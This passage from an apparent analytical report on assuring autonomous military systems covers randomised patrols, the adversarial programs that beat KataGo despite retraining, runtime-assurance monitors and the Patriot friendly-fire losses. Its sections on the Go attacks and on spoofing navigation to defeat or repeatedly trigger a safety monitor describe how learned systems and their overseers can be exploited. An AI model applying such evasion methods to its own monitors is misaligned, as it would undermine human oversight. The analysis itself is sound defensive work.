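Security agencies have used this kind of lottery since 2007, when police at Los Angeles International Airport began randomising their checkpoints on the roads into the airport and their dog patrols in the terminals. They used software called the Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes (ARMOR), which is unrelated to the image-recognition defence of the same name. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes how the software treats the airport as a Stackelberg security game, in which the defender commits to a set of probabilities and the attacker observes them before picking the best response. Milind Tambe, who led the research, explained in *Police behaving predictably* that the dice are "intelligently loaded" because evenly random patrols would not guarantee the quality of protection.

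The assumption that attackers watch first may be wrong. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) gives an example of a game in which the defender's best probabilities depend on whether the attacker has observed them. The patrol game avoids this problem because the intruder gains exactly what the navy loses, and in such games the same probabilities are best in both cases.

Other agencies followed the airport's example. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) lists a scheduler for US air marshals, in use since 2009, and PROTECT, which plans Coast Guard patrols in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports.

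Attacks on airports are rare with or without these schedules, so it is hard to say how much safer the schedules made anyone. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that Los Angeles airport police seized significantly more firearms and drugs after they started using ARMOR, and that they kept using it for another ten years because of internal evaluations. The seizures are weak evidence because there was no comparison airport, and a schedule that deterred smugglers could just as well have reduced seizures. The ten years of use show that a police force can work with a schedule it does not choose, even though commanders might have been expected to resist it.

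Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, warned that the usual tests in computer science, such as proofs that a schedule is optimal, may be largely irrelevant to whether it works. Such proofs assume that the model of the attacker is correct. *Security Applications* (2009) adds that researchers often cannot run controlled experiments on a deployed system, and that laboratory experiments leave out features of the real problem. In Boston, researchers compared PROTECT's schedules with schedules drawn up by people, and a team playing the attacker assessed the patrols before and after PROTECT was introduced. The results were judged good enough to extend the system to New York. The largest field test, by duration and number of officers, took place on the Los Angeles Metro.

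All of these systems direct people. A navy could use the same lottery for an autonomous boat, and could more easily ensure that it was followed. But the lottery hides only where the boat goes, so it gives no protection if the boat reliably makes the same mistake once it gets there.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

The clearest evidence of such a mistake comes from the board game Go. The program KataGo plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but played so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

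Its main method was to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not recognise the danger until it was too late to save the ring. The attack could still succeed when KataGo searched longer, examining up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, then learned the method and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

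KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers trained an earlier attacking program further, and it won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the newer attacks. The researchers adapted their program again, and it beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The new ring was larger and more oblong than the original, but a human could still have dealt with it easily. Changing the design of KataGo's neural network did not stop newly trained attackers either.

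The defences cut the attacker's win rate from 97% to 56%, and the researchers thought that retraining might have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But two rounds of repairs did not fix a known weakness, even in a game with fixed rules and a fully visible board.

In these games KataGo was more predictable to its attackers than to its developer. Nobody could have listed its moves in advance, but the attackers needed to know only that it would misjudge one kind of position. Choosing at random between moves it rated equally good would not have helped, because the fault lay in the ratings. Similarly, a patrol boat could vary its route every hour and still ignore every low grey craft that approached bow-on.

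The Go researchers could play as many games as they liked against an exact copy of the program they were attacking, which an opponent at sea may be unable to do. An intruder who has to test each idea on the real boat gets few attempts and may be caught. These limits disappear if the intruder captures a boat, steals its software, or can download the model it was built on. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) points out that developers often adapt a public image-recognition model by retraining only a small part of it. Weaknesses in the rest are likely to survive, and anyone can search the public model for them for as long as they like.

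### One flaw in every copy

A single exploit is more useful to an opponent if it works on a whole fleet. Scharre argues that a software flaw in one autonomous weapon is likely to exist in every other weapon of the same type, so an armed force has to consider the damage they could all do if they failed together. People make mistakes too, but he writes that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to all make exactly the same one.

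Suppose the navy has 20 anchorages, and a trick has a 5% chance of fooling any given guard. If 20 human crews respond independently, the trick will fool one of them on average, and the chance that it fools ten or more is about one in 90 million. If 20 identical boats guard the anchorages, the average is still one, so a certifier who looks only at the average will see no difference. But there is a 5% chance that the trick fools all 20 boats.

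The opponent also learns more from fooling a boat than from fooling a crew. A trick that works on one boat will probably work on the other 19 in similar conditions, whereas fooling one crew reveals little about the next. He can test the trick somewhere unimportant and wait to repeat it until it matters.

Scharre somewhat overstates the contrast. Crews who went to the same school and follow the same manual share blind spots, so their errors are not independent. Copies also have an advantage, because engineers can repair all 20 boats with one update, whereas retraining 20 crews takes months. But this helps little if the opponent uses the trick everywhere on the same morning.

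Scharre draws a comparison with automated share trading. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. US prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, which Scharre treats as a possible case of behavioural hacking, though researchers dispute how much his trading contributed to the fall. Exchanges have since introduced automatic halts when prices fall too fast, but Scharre notes that no outside authority can impose a similar halt in war.

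### Four ways to be harder to exploit

A navy can certify a set of permitted actions and let an autonomous boat choose freely among them. It can also share the boat's plans only with its own people, vary the software across the fleet, or change the boat's behaviour often. Each of these options has drawbacks beyond the engineering work it requires.

| Approach | Testing | Coordination | Legal review |
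|---|---|---|---|
| Certify a set of actions | Trials of every permitted action, and of the ways they combine | The officer has to be ready for any of them | Lawyers can review the limits once, if the limits are clear |
| Share plans only with operators | Checks on how well the secret holds | A secure channel, and a greater risk of surprising friendly craft | Reviewers need access to the plans, and investigators need records of them |
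| Vary the copies | Separate trials for each version | Crews and mechanics have to learn several versions | For armed systems, a review of each version that behaves differently |
| Change often | New trials after each substantial change | Officers' experience goes out of date | For armed systems, repeated reviews |

**Certifying a set of actions.** Suppose the boat may wait at any of 12 stations near the north entrance, travel at any speed up to 15 knots, and turn back at any time, as long as it stays 50 metres from other craft and keeps the entrance within sensor range. If the certifier has evidence that every permitted action is acceptable under the stated conditions, the boat can choose among them in any way, including at random. The certificate then covers the limits on the boat's behaviour, and a separate mechanism has to keep the boat within them.

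The US Navy does something similar with Aegis, its shipboard air-defence system. According to Feldman and colleagues, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew studies the coming mission before each deployment and prepares packages of semi-automatic and automatic behaviour. The captain can then activate any of them. The crew knows all the packages, but an opponent has to guess which one is in use.

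To rule out a failure rate of 5% or more from one station, the navy needs 59 approaches without a failure, which takes four days at 16 a day. Doing this for all 12 stations takes 708 approaches, or 45 days. The navy could instead run 59 approaches in total, drawing the station at random each time, as the boat will in service. That would support a claim about the average failure rate over all the stations, but an intruder who knew that the boat was at its worst station would face a higher rate than the average. The shorter test therefore assumes that the boat's station stays secret, and someone has to defend that assumption in the assurance case.

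Actions that are acceptable individually can also be unacceptable in combination. With 12 stations and six moves in a watch, there are 12^6 possible sequences, or nearly three million. The certifier therefore needs a rule that makes each step acceptable whatever came before it and always leaves the boat at least one permitted next step.

A certified set of actions partly removes the need to explain an autonomous system's choices. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), a military lawyer asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating between lawful and unlawful targets if nobody can explain its outcome. If every action in the set is lawful in the circumstances, the reviewer does not need to know why the boat chose one over another. This works for waiting stations and speeds, because the boat can measure its own position and speed. It does not work for a limit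 such as "fire only at combatants", because compliance depends on the classifier the lawyer is worried about. A navy that armed the boat could therefore reasonably randomise its waiting stations but not its choice of targets.

**Sharing plans only with operators.** The watch officer can receive each day's draw in the morning, so that staff ashore can fully predict what the boat will do while an opponent at sea cannot. Every extra person who knows the draw makes a leak more likely. If each of them independently has a 5% chance of giving it away on a given day, the chance of a leak is 30% with seven people and just over the patrol game's one-third limit with eight. The draw also has to be truly random. If the software computes it from the date, an opponent with a copy of the program can work out the whole year's schedule.

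Some behaviour should stay predictable, even to an opponent. CNAS (2024) argues that armed forces need shared rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft, particularly in the Indo-Pacific, because their inexperience with such craft increases the risk of accidents and unintended conflict. A rival navy that cannot tell whether an approaching boat is turning away or attacking may fire first. The boat should therefore follow the ordinary collision-avoidance rules every time, and be unpredictable only in where it waits and when it moves.

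**Varying the copies.** Feldman and colleagues observe that developers tend to settle on one "best" model for a given set of data, which gives an opponent a single point of failure to attack. They recommend building several different models for the same task. If the navy used five versions of the classifier, it would have to run a separate set of trials for each. Ruling out a 1% failure rate for every version would take a total of 1,495 approaches without a failure, or 94 days, compared with 19 days for one version.

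The extra versions may also be worse. If the best misses 1% of craft and the other four miss 3%, a fleet divided equally among them misses 2.6% of ordinary traffic. But an exploit does less damage to a mixed fleet. Suppose an exploit always beats one version and has a one-in-four chance of beating a boat that runs any other. In a fleet of 20, it would beat all 20 boats if they all ran the vulnerable version, but only eight on average if four boats ran each of the five versions.

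That calculation depends on how often a trick that works on one version also works on another. The Go results are discouraging, since a human using one method beat several programs built by different teams. Before paying for variety, the navy should measure how often attacks that beat one version also beat the others.

Feldman and colleagues also want developers to revise or rebuild their models regularly, so that an opponent who obtains one cannot rely on it for long. In the University of York's *pyramid of predictability*, the ideal for a regulator in a field such as nuclear energy is that engineers verify and validate every change under all conditions. Frequent software changes move the navy further from that ideal, so certifiers have reason to dislike them.

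Frequent changes help most when the navy can replace each version before an opponent finds an exploit for it. Suppose the navy tests each new version for 19 days while the old one stays in service, so it can replace the software every 19 days at best. An opponent who takes 30 days to find an exploit for a new version is always too late, but one who takes ten has a working exploit for nine days in every 19. This assumes that each change makes the old exploit useless and forces the opponent to start again. That did not happen in Go, where the researchers adapted an existing attacking program, as a competent opponent would.

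Changing behaviour within a certified set requires much less testing than changing the software. If the navy has tested each of the 12 stations separately, it can draw from them at random again without new trials. It could redraw the stations every hour and change the software only to repair flaws.

### When to accept being exploitable

Unlike a randomised patrol, a fixed one performs no worse after a leak. The navy can tell its red team everything about the boat, let them plan for a month, and measure the loss. In the patrol game that loss is 1, and it would still be 1 if a spy copied the plans. The randomised patrol's loss of 0.75 depends on a secret, and the navy may not find out for months that the secret has leaked.

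Danks told Increment that some trick will always exist, so the practical question is whether designers can make it too hard to be worth the adversary's effort. An opponent who has to hire two fishing boats and wait for calm weather to get past an unarmed sentry may not bother if he can only reach a few moored barges. The same opponent would spend years looking for a trick that could turn a fleet of armed boats on friendly ships, so a certifier should accept much less exploitability in that fleet.

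The navy can reasonably accept an exploit only when it knows what the exploit is and how much damage it can do. The patrol game meets this condition because the losses are in the table. KataGo's flaw did not meet the condition before the researchers published it, because KataGo's developer had no reason to suspect that a beginner's blunder could lose the game. The navy cannot set a limit on the loss from flaws of that kind by analysing the boat alone, so it has to limit what the boat can damage or put another guard behind it.

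A known weakness also makes the opponent more predictable. If the boat always guards the north, a sensible intruder will come by the south, so the navy knows where to put its other defences. Suppose it posts a lookout at the south entrance, which halves the average damage there. The navy now loses 0.5 with the fixed patrol and would lose 0.43 with the best lottery. A one-in-six chance of a leak would cancel that difference, and most commanders would probably keep the boat in the north and post a lookout in the south.

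## Enforcing limits while the system operates

If a navy lets its patrol boat choose freely within certified limits, something on board has to keep the boat inside them. Runtime assurance does this with a simple, checked monitor that overrides the complex software when the boat is about to cross a limit. Suppose the limit is a line on the chart that keeps the boat out of the ferry channel. (All figures for the boat are again illustrative.)

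### How the override works

The usual design, called the Simplex architecture, repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command. On the boat this is the planner, which might call for full speed towards a suspicious craft on the far side of the ferry channel.
2. The monitor predicts where the boat would end up if it followed that command for one more step and then braked.
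3. The switch applies a rule. If the boat could still stop short of the line, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the switch connects the fallback controller.
4. The fallback controller brakes the boat and holds it where it stops.
5. The planner gets control back when a release condition holds, for instance when the boat is stationary and the planner's new command leads away from the line.

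The monitor has to act while the boat can still recover. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor keeps the vehicle within what they call the safe set, the states from which recovery is still possible.

The condition for returning control to the planner also matters. If the planner regains control the moment the danger passes, it may head straight back to the line, and the boat will switch back and forth between the planner and the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and note that it can wear out machinery. A "latched" design avoids it by keeping the fallback in control until a separate condition holds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US F-16s uses this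 design. When it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g, and keeps control until the aircraft's path clears the ground. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The pilot was the "complex controller" in that case, and the design worked without any model of how he flew.

### Why only part of the system needs the strictest checks

If the monitor, switch and fallback work, the boat stays out of the ferry channel whatever the planner commands, so engineers can reserve their strictest verification for those three parts. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and need not be repeated when that controller changes. A navy that retrains the boat's classifier every month would still have to repeat its detection trials, but not its proof that the boat stays out of the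 ferry channel.

The three parts also depend on the hardware and software they run on. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the guarantee holds only if the fallback and the switching logic run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the protection. The navy should therefore give the three parts their own computer and power supply, and verify the position sensors, throttle and engine controls that they use. The Department of Defense lists the extra verification and computing load among the method's drawbacks.

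Engineers can sometimes use a fallback that they cannot verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace advance verification. The monitor tests each escape route that the fallback computes, and if a new route fails the test, the vehicle follows the last one that passed. In simulations, this prevented collisions among groups of F-16s flown by neural networks that sometimes issued unsafe commands. The method relies more heavily on the monitor, which now has to check whole routes.

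The planner's quality still matters. A planner that kept heading for the line would never enter the ferry channel, but it would spend most of the watch in fallback.

### Where the monitor has to act

The distance at which the monitor must act is

d = v × t + v²/(2a) + e,

where v is the boat's speed, t the delay before the brakes bite, a the braking rate and e the largest error in the boat's position. At 15 metres a second, close to the boat's top speed, a delay of 2 seconds covers 30 metres. Braking at 1.5 m/s² takes another 75 metres. With a position error of up to 20 metres, the monitor must act 125 metres before the line.

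Halving the speed reduces the distance to 54 metres, because braking distance depends on the square of speed. The monitor should recalculate the distance continuously so the planner can bring the vehicle closer to the line by slowing it down.

Suppose an opponent broadcasts a false navigation signal that makes the boat appear 200 metres farther from the line than it is. When the monitor reads 125 metres to go, the boat is already 75 metres past the line. Although the monitor, switch and fallback all work as designed, the boat covers another 105 metres while reacting and braking, and stops 180 metres inside the ferry channel.

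A wider margin would not solve this, because if the navy added 200 metres, the opponent could shift the signal by 300. The monitor needs a second source of position that the same signal cannot corrupt, such as radar distances to a breakwater and a lighthouse. Suppose these fix the boat's position to within 30 metres. If the monitor uses whichever reading puts the boat nearer the line, and acts at 135 metres from it, a false satellite signal alone can no longer take the boat across. A second satellite receiver would not help, since the false signal would affect both. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a study of runtime assurance for perception, notes that different algorithms or kinds of sensor are less likely to fail together.

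The designers of Auto GCAS also had to plan for bad data, because a failed navigation unit could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Auto GCAS therefore does not intervene when a system it depends on has failed. That is reasonable with a pilot aboard, but an uncrewed boat whose position sensors give conflicting readings needs a fallback that works without position data, such as reversing its engines and dropping anchor.

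### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a model of a system meets a stated requirement in every case the model allows, whereas trials cover only the cases that testers run. For the ferry channel, engineers can prove that a boat that starts to react 125 metres from the line will stop short of it, provided that its speed, delay and position error never exceed the stated values and its braking never falls below 1.5 m/s². They can also prove that the monitor's code calculates the distance correctly and that the switch never leaves the boat without a controller.

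The proof does not show that the real boat meets those conditions. If a heavy load cuts braking to 1.2 m/s², the boat needs 94 metres to brake instead of 75 and may cross the line by 19 metres. The theorem is still true but no longer applies to the boat. Sea trials therefore have to establish the braking rate, and the assurance case has to include it as a separate claim.

Perception is harder because engineers struggle to state what they want to prove. To prove that the classifier never misses a dinghy, they would need a mathematical description of every image that contains one, including images with spray on the lens, and nobody has such a description. According to a Department of Defense web page on testing, formal methods for systems with a finite number of states do not extend to dynamic, unstructured environments, though they work for a simple fallback controller.

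Researchers usually take one photograph that the network labels correctly and prove that no change to its pixels, up to a stated size, will alter the label. The proof covers a vast number of images, but all of them are almost identical to the original.

Tools for such proofs have become powerful. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers had built in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108.

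The 94% describes the tools' success on cases that researchers chose for the contest, and most of those cases are far from a camera at sea:

- A network for aircraft collision avoidance has about 13,000 parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) and only five inputs.
- The largest network has 138 million parameters, but it supplied only 18 cases.
- Two vision transformers, small versions of a common modern design for image recognition, have about 70,000 parameters each, because the researchers who proposed them shrank them to make verification feasible.
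- One set of cases covers a moving camera, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A patrol boat's camera rolls with every wave.

Provable networks also tend to be less accurate than a navy would want. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers that researchers had trained to be easy to verify, using tiny pictures from ten categories. One classifier labelled 84% of the pictures correctly, and for 66% the tool could also prove that the label would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to about 1% of its range. A similar network labelled 57% correctly, and the tool could prove that the label would withstand changes of up to about 3% for 35% of the pictures.

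The tools can also be wrong. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that others can check, which would remove the need to trust the tool.

Some researchers try to make proofs reflect real conditions more closely by putting an image generator in front of the network. In one set of contest cases, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using generated runway images. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, so a proof can cover a whole range of positions instead of the area around one photograph. But the proof does not cover a puddle or a shadow that the generator cannot draw. Faster tools will allow proofs about larger networks, but they cannot fill the gaps in the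 generator's description of the world.

### Flight evidence from the X-62A

The best-known flight tests of learned controllers under a safety monitor used the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School. In late 2022 the Air Force and DARPA let machine-learning software fly it. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the aircraft's "safety trips" system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot.

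Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said the learned controllers were "completely unproven", but every flight test counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. The tests led to a dogfight against a human pilot in September 2023. After the first flights, DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. These results support testing learned controllers in the air behind a monitor instead of relying on simulators.

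The school has since given the software harder tasks. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026, AI agents used live infrared sensor data to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights.

These flights are good evidence that an old, fixed monitor can make it safe to try new software. They are weaker evidence for uncrewed craft, because the last step of the fallback was for a human pilot to take over.

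A newer kind of monitor takes over gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on the X-62A in September 2024. It blends two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, with λ = e^(−βh),

where h is the remaining safety margin and β sets how sharply the fallback takes over. On the patrol boat, with h in metres and β at 0.035, the fallback would have a 3% share of control with 100 metres to spare, 50% with 20 metres, and full control with none.

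The X-62A's fallback was a level 180-degree turn. Over five flights, a pilot tried to break through a map boundary, a height floor and ceiling, and g-force limits. The system completed all 14 test points and kept the aircraft within the map and height limits. The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the control system's response was more complicated than in the simplified model used for the proof. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a height limit, and the monitor intervened earlier than necessary above the floor.

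By the formula for trials without a failure, 14 successes rule out only a failure rate of 19% or more. The mathematics, together with flights showing that the simplified model was nearly right, provides stronger support. However, a human flew these tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related monitor supervising a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The published flights therefore tested learned controllers only with the older safety trips, not with the newer monitor.

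### Limits that a monitor can check

A monitor can enforce a limit only if it can determine from trustworthy measurements whether the boat is about to exceed that limit. The Department of Defense calls it a significant challenge to define a boundary that involves many variables and check it in real time. Some of the patrol boat's limits would be fairly easy to check, and others would be impossible. The last two limits in the table would apply only if the navy armed the boat.

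| Limit | What the monitor would measure | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the ferry channel | Position, from satellite signals and radar | An opponent fools both |
| Stay below 5 m/s near moored ships | Speed and position | A strong current carries the boat along |
| Stay 50 metres from other craft | Radar distance | The radar misses a low wooden boat |
| Keep the weapon locked without an officer's authorisation from the past two minutes | The lock, a coded message and a clock | Someone steals the codes |
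| Fire only at combatants | No sensor measures this | The monitor needs a judgement as difficult as the one it is checking |

Whether a person is a combatant can depend on which force they belong to, what they are doing and whether they are trying to surrender. To judge this from camera images, the monitor would need a classifier about as complex as the one it supervises, and engineers could not verify either classifier to the standard a monitor needs.

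The navy can still place checkable limits on the decision. For example, it could keep the weapon locked except in an area that civilian traffic never enters, and require an officer to approve each shot. Such limits reduce how many people a wrong identification can harm, but they do not make the identification correct.

A monitor also cannot enforce the claim that the boat detects 95 craft in 100, because it cannot react to an intruder that no sensor picks up. Runtime assurance can support the assurance case's claim about safe conduct, but the detection claim still depends on trials.

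### When the fallback does harm

A monitor designed for the worst case will often intervene unnecessarily. On a typical day, the boat's delay might be half a second and its position error five metres, so it could stop safely from 88 metres, but the monitor still intervenes at 125. In a passage 400 metres wide with a forbidden line on each side, the two margins leave a strip only 150 metres wide in which the boat can travel towards either line at full speed. Smaller margins would give the boat more room but make it more likely to cross a line.

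The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. They counted an intervention as needless if the pilot still had more than 1.5 seconds left to start a recovery. Keeping such interventions rare was important in getting pilots to accept the system.

A fallback that is safe in peacetime may be dangerous in combat. Stopping is sensible for a boat in a quiet harbour, but under fire it makes the boat an easy target. An aeroplane cannot stop, so its fallback may be to fly in circles, which leaves it exposed within range of enemy missiles. Even in peacetime, Auto GCAS has to stay inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause an accident.

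The navy could give the boat several fallbacks, such as stopping, retreating behind the breakwater or continuing along the last route that passed the monitor's check. Engineers would have to verify the rule that chooses among them. The limits may also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft system that responds to the most urgent danger first, so it might cross a forbidden boundary to avoid hitting the ground. The certifier should therefore decide beforehand which limit the boat may break when it cannot keep them all, for instance when a fishing boat forces it towards the ferry channel.

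An opponent may also trigger the fallback on purpose. The rule of using whichever position reading is nearer the line stops a false signal from sending the boat into the ferry channel. But an opponent can shift the signal the other way, so that the boat appears to be at the line when it is still 200 metres short, and the boat will stop unnecessarily. If each stop lasts five minutes and the opponent triggers one every ten minutes, the boat spends half the watch stopped. Releasing the boat sooner would waste less time but bring back the chatter, and dropping the rule would let the opponent send the boat into the ferry channel again.

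The navy can instead make each stop less useful to the opponent. A stopped boat can keep scanning and reporting, and each unexplained stop can raise an alarm ashore so that the officer can send the launch. Testers should have the red team trigger the fallback as often as possible and measure how many approaching craft the boat still detects. The opponent gains little if the boat detects 95 in 100 from wherever it stops, but if he can make it stop behind a headland, he can leave the north entrance unwatched.

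## How over-reliance and under-reliance cause failures

When the patrol boat's monitor stops the boat and raises an alarm, the watch officer ashore has to decide whether to send the launch. An officer who sends it every time will soon have an exhausted crew and a badly covered south entrance. One who has seen twenty pointless stops may not send it for the twenty-first. The boat works identically in both cases. (All figures for the boat are again illustrative.)

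In 1997 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", which are now the usual technical terms. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) applied the idea of misuse to the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, traced the crews' errors to designers who automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking that people could do that work.

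### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

Suppose 1,000 craft come near the anchorage in a month and 10 of them are hostile. A detector flags 95% of the hostile craft and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average the month looks like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 59 alarms, or 16%, are real. The detector is right about 95% of craft of either kind, but harmless craft are so much more common that the 5% it gets wrong produce the other 49.5 alarms.

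An officer who answers these alarms finds nothing five times out of six, and will probably start to answer fewer of them. If the officer answers only one alarm in six and cannot tell real alarms from false ones, the navy will respond to about 1.6 of the 10 hostile craft, even though the contractor can truthfully say that the detector catches 95% of them.

A higher catch rate would hardly help. If the detector caught every hostile craft, 17% of its alarms would be real instead of 16%. Cutting the rate of wrong flags from 5% to 0.5% would raise the share of real alarms to 66%, and it might be worth missing more intruders to achieve this. A detector that catches 80% of intruders and wrongly flags 0.5% gives about 13 alarms a month, of which 8 are real, and an officer may well answer all 13.

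The share of alarms that are real also depends on how much of the traffic is hostile. If war breaks out and 200 craft in 1,000 are hostile, the original detector's alarms will be real 83% of the time, with the same software. An officer who learned to dismiss alarms in peacetime will then rely on the detector far too little. Months of experience under one threat can be poor preparation for another, so officers need to adjust their reliance when the threat changes as well as when the machine does.

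### How a clean record leads people to stop checking

The table also shows how misuse begins. Of the craft the detector does not flag, one in 1,900 is an intruder. Checking every unflagged craft against a second radar, at a minute each, would take the officer almost 16 hours a month and find one intruder every two months. Most officers with other work would stop checking, and it is hard to call them careless. But then nobody would be checking the unflagged craft if the detector later developed a fault.

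Complacency is most likely with a machine that has worked well for a long time. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how long periods of successful operation make people skip checks they would otherwise have made. A clean record is evidence of reliability, but only for the conditions in which the system has operated.

Automation bias differs slightly from complacency, in which the officer is not looking. A biased officer looks at the screen and accepts its answer without searching for other evidence. The display can encourage this. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's control station shows the computers' conclusions as icons. An icon for an enemy missile looks the same whether the evidence behind it is overwhelming or marginal.

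Hawley found that people who only supervise also notice abnormal situations later, take longer to regain control, and over the years lose the skill to do the job by hand. The general who commissioned his study of Patriot asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect anyone to sustain this kind of vigilance. He also rejects the common belief that automation reduces the need for training, because a supervisor has to understand both the task and the machine.

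Even an alert supervisor needs time to notice a failure and stop it. Scharre notes that the damage from a failing system depends on how hazardous its task is and how long it runs before someone corrects it. If a weapon can fire every ten seconds, and its supervisor needs 40 seconds to realise that something is wrong and 20 more to stop it, it can fire six times even with a human formally on the loop. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

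### The Tornado

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot missile system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been a warhead, but Patriot operates lower down, in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

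During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army used Patriot against ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry's findings on the night of 22 March. A Tornado returning from Iraq was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

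The symbol appeared because engineers had programmed Patriot's computer with very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The British board thought the criteria should have covered only the known missile threat from Iraq.

The crew could have done little to check the symbol. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. They could query aircraft in an encrypted mode, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own IFF equipment had also failed, most likely from a loss of power, and the cockpit did not display the fault.

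The Patriot crew's best option was to wait. The board believed that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had concentrated on teaching them to recognise generic threats rather than spot false alarms. US Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

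According to Hawley's 2007 study, the crew had less than ten seconds, not a minute, so they could do little more than accept or reject the symbol. With a minute, they might have called the neighbouring battery. Whichever figure is right, the crew over-relied on Patriot because their commanders had taught them to.

The commanders had reason to doubt Patriot's target identifications. Ding (2024) notes in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, that operational tests had already shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army did not correct the fault or tell crews about it in training.

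The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged during the war, amid 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. If one friendly aircraft in 100 failed to answer an IFF query, more than 40 would fail to answer for every enemy missile, so silence alone would be very weak evidence of an attack. The Board found that the encrypted IFF system performed very poorly during the war, as it had in many training exercises.

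Two wrongful engagements in 41,000 flights is a rate of about 0.005%, which would look very good in an acceptance test. Testers would need about 61,500 flights without a mistake to show that the true rate was lower. But American Patriot units fired on only 11 occasions in the war, and two of those engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone brought a launcher to ready.

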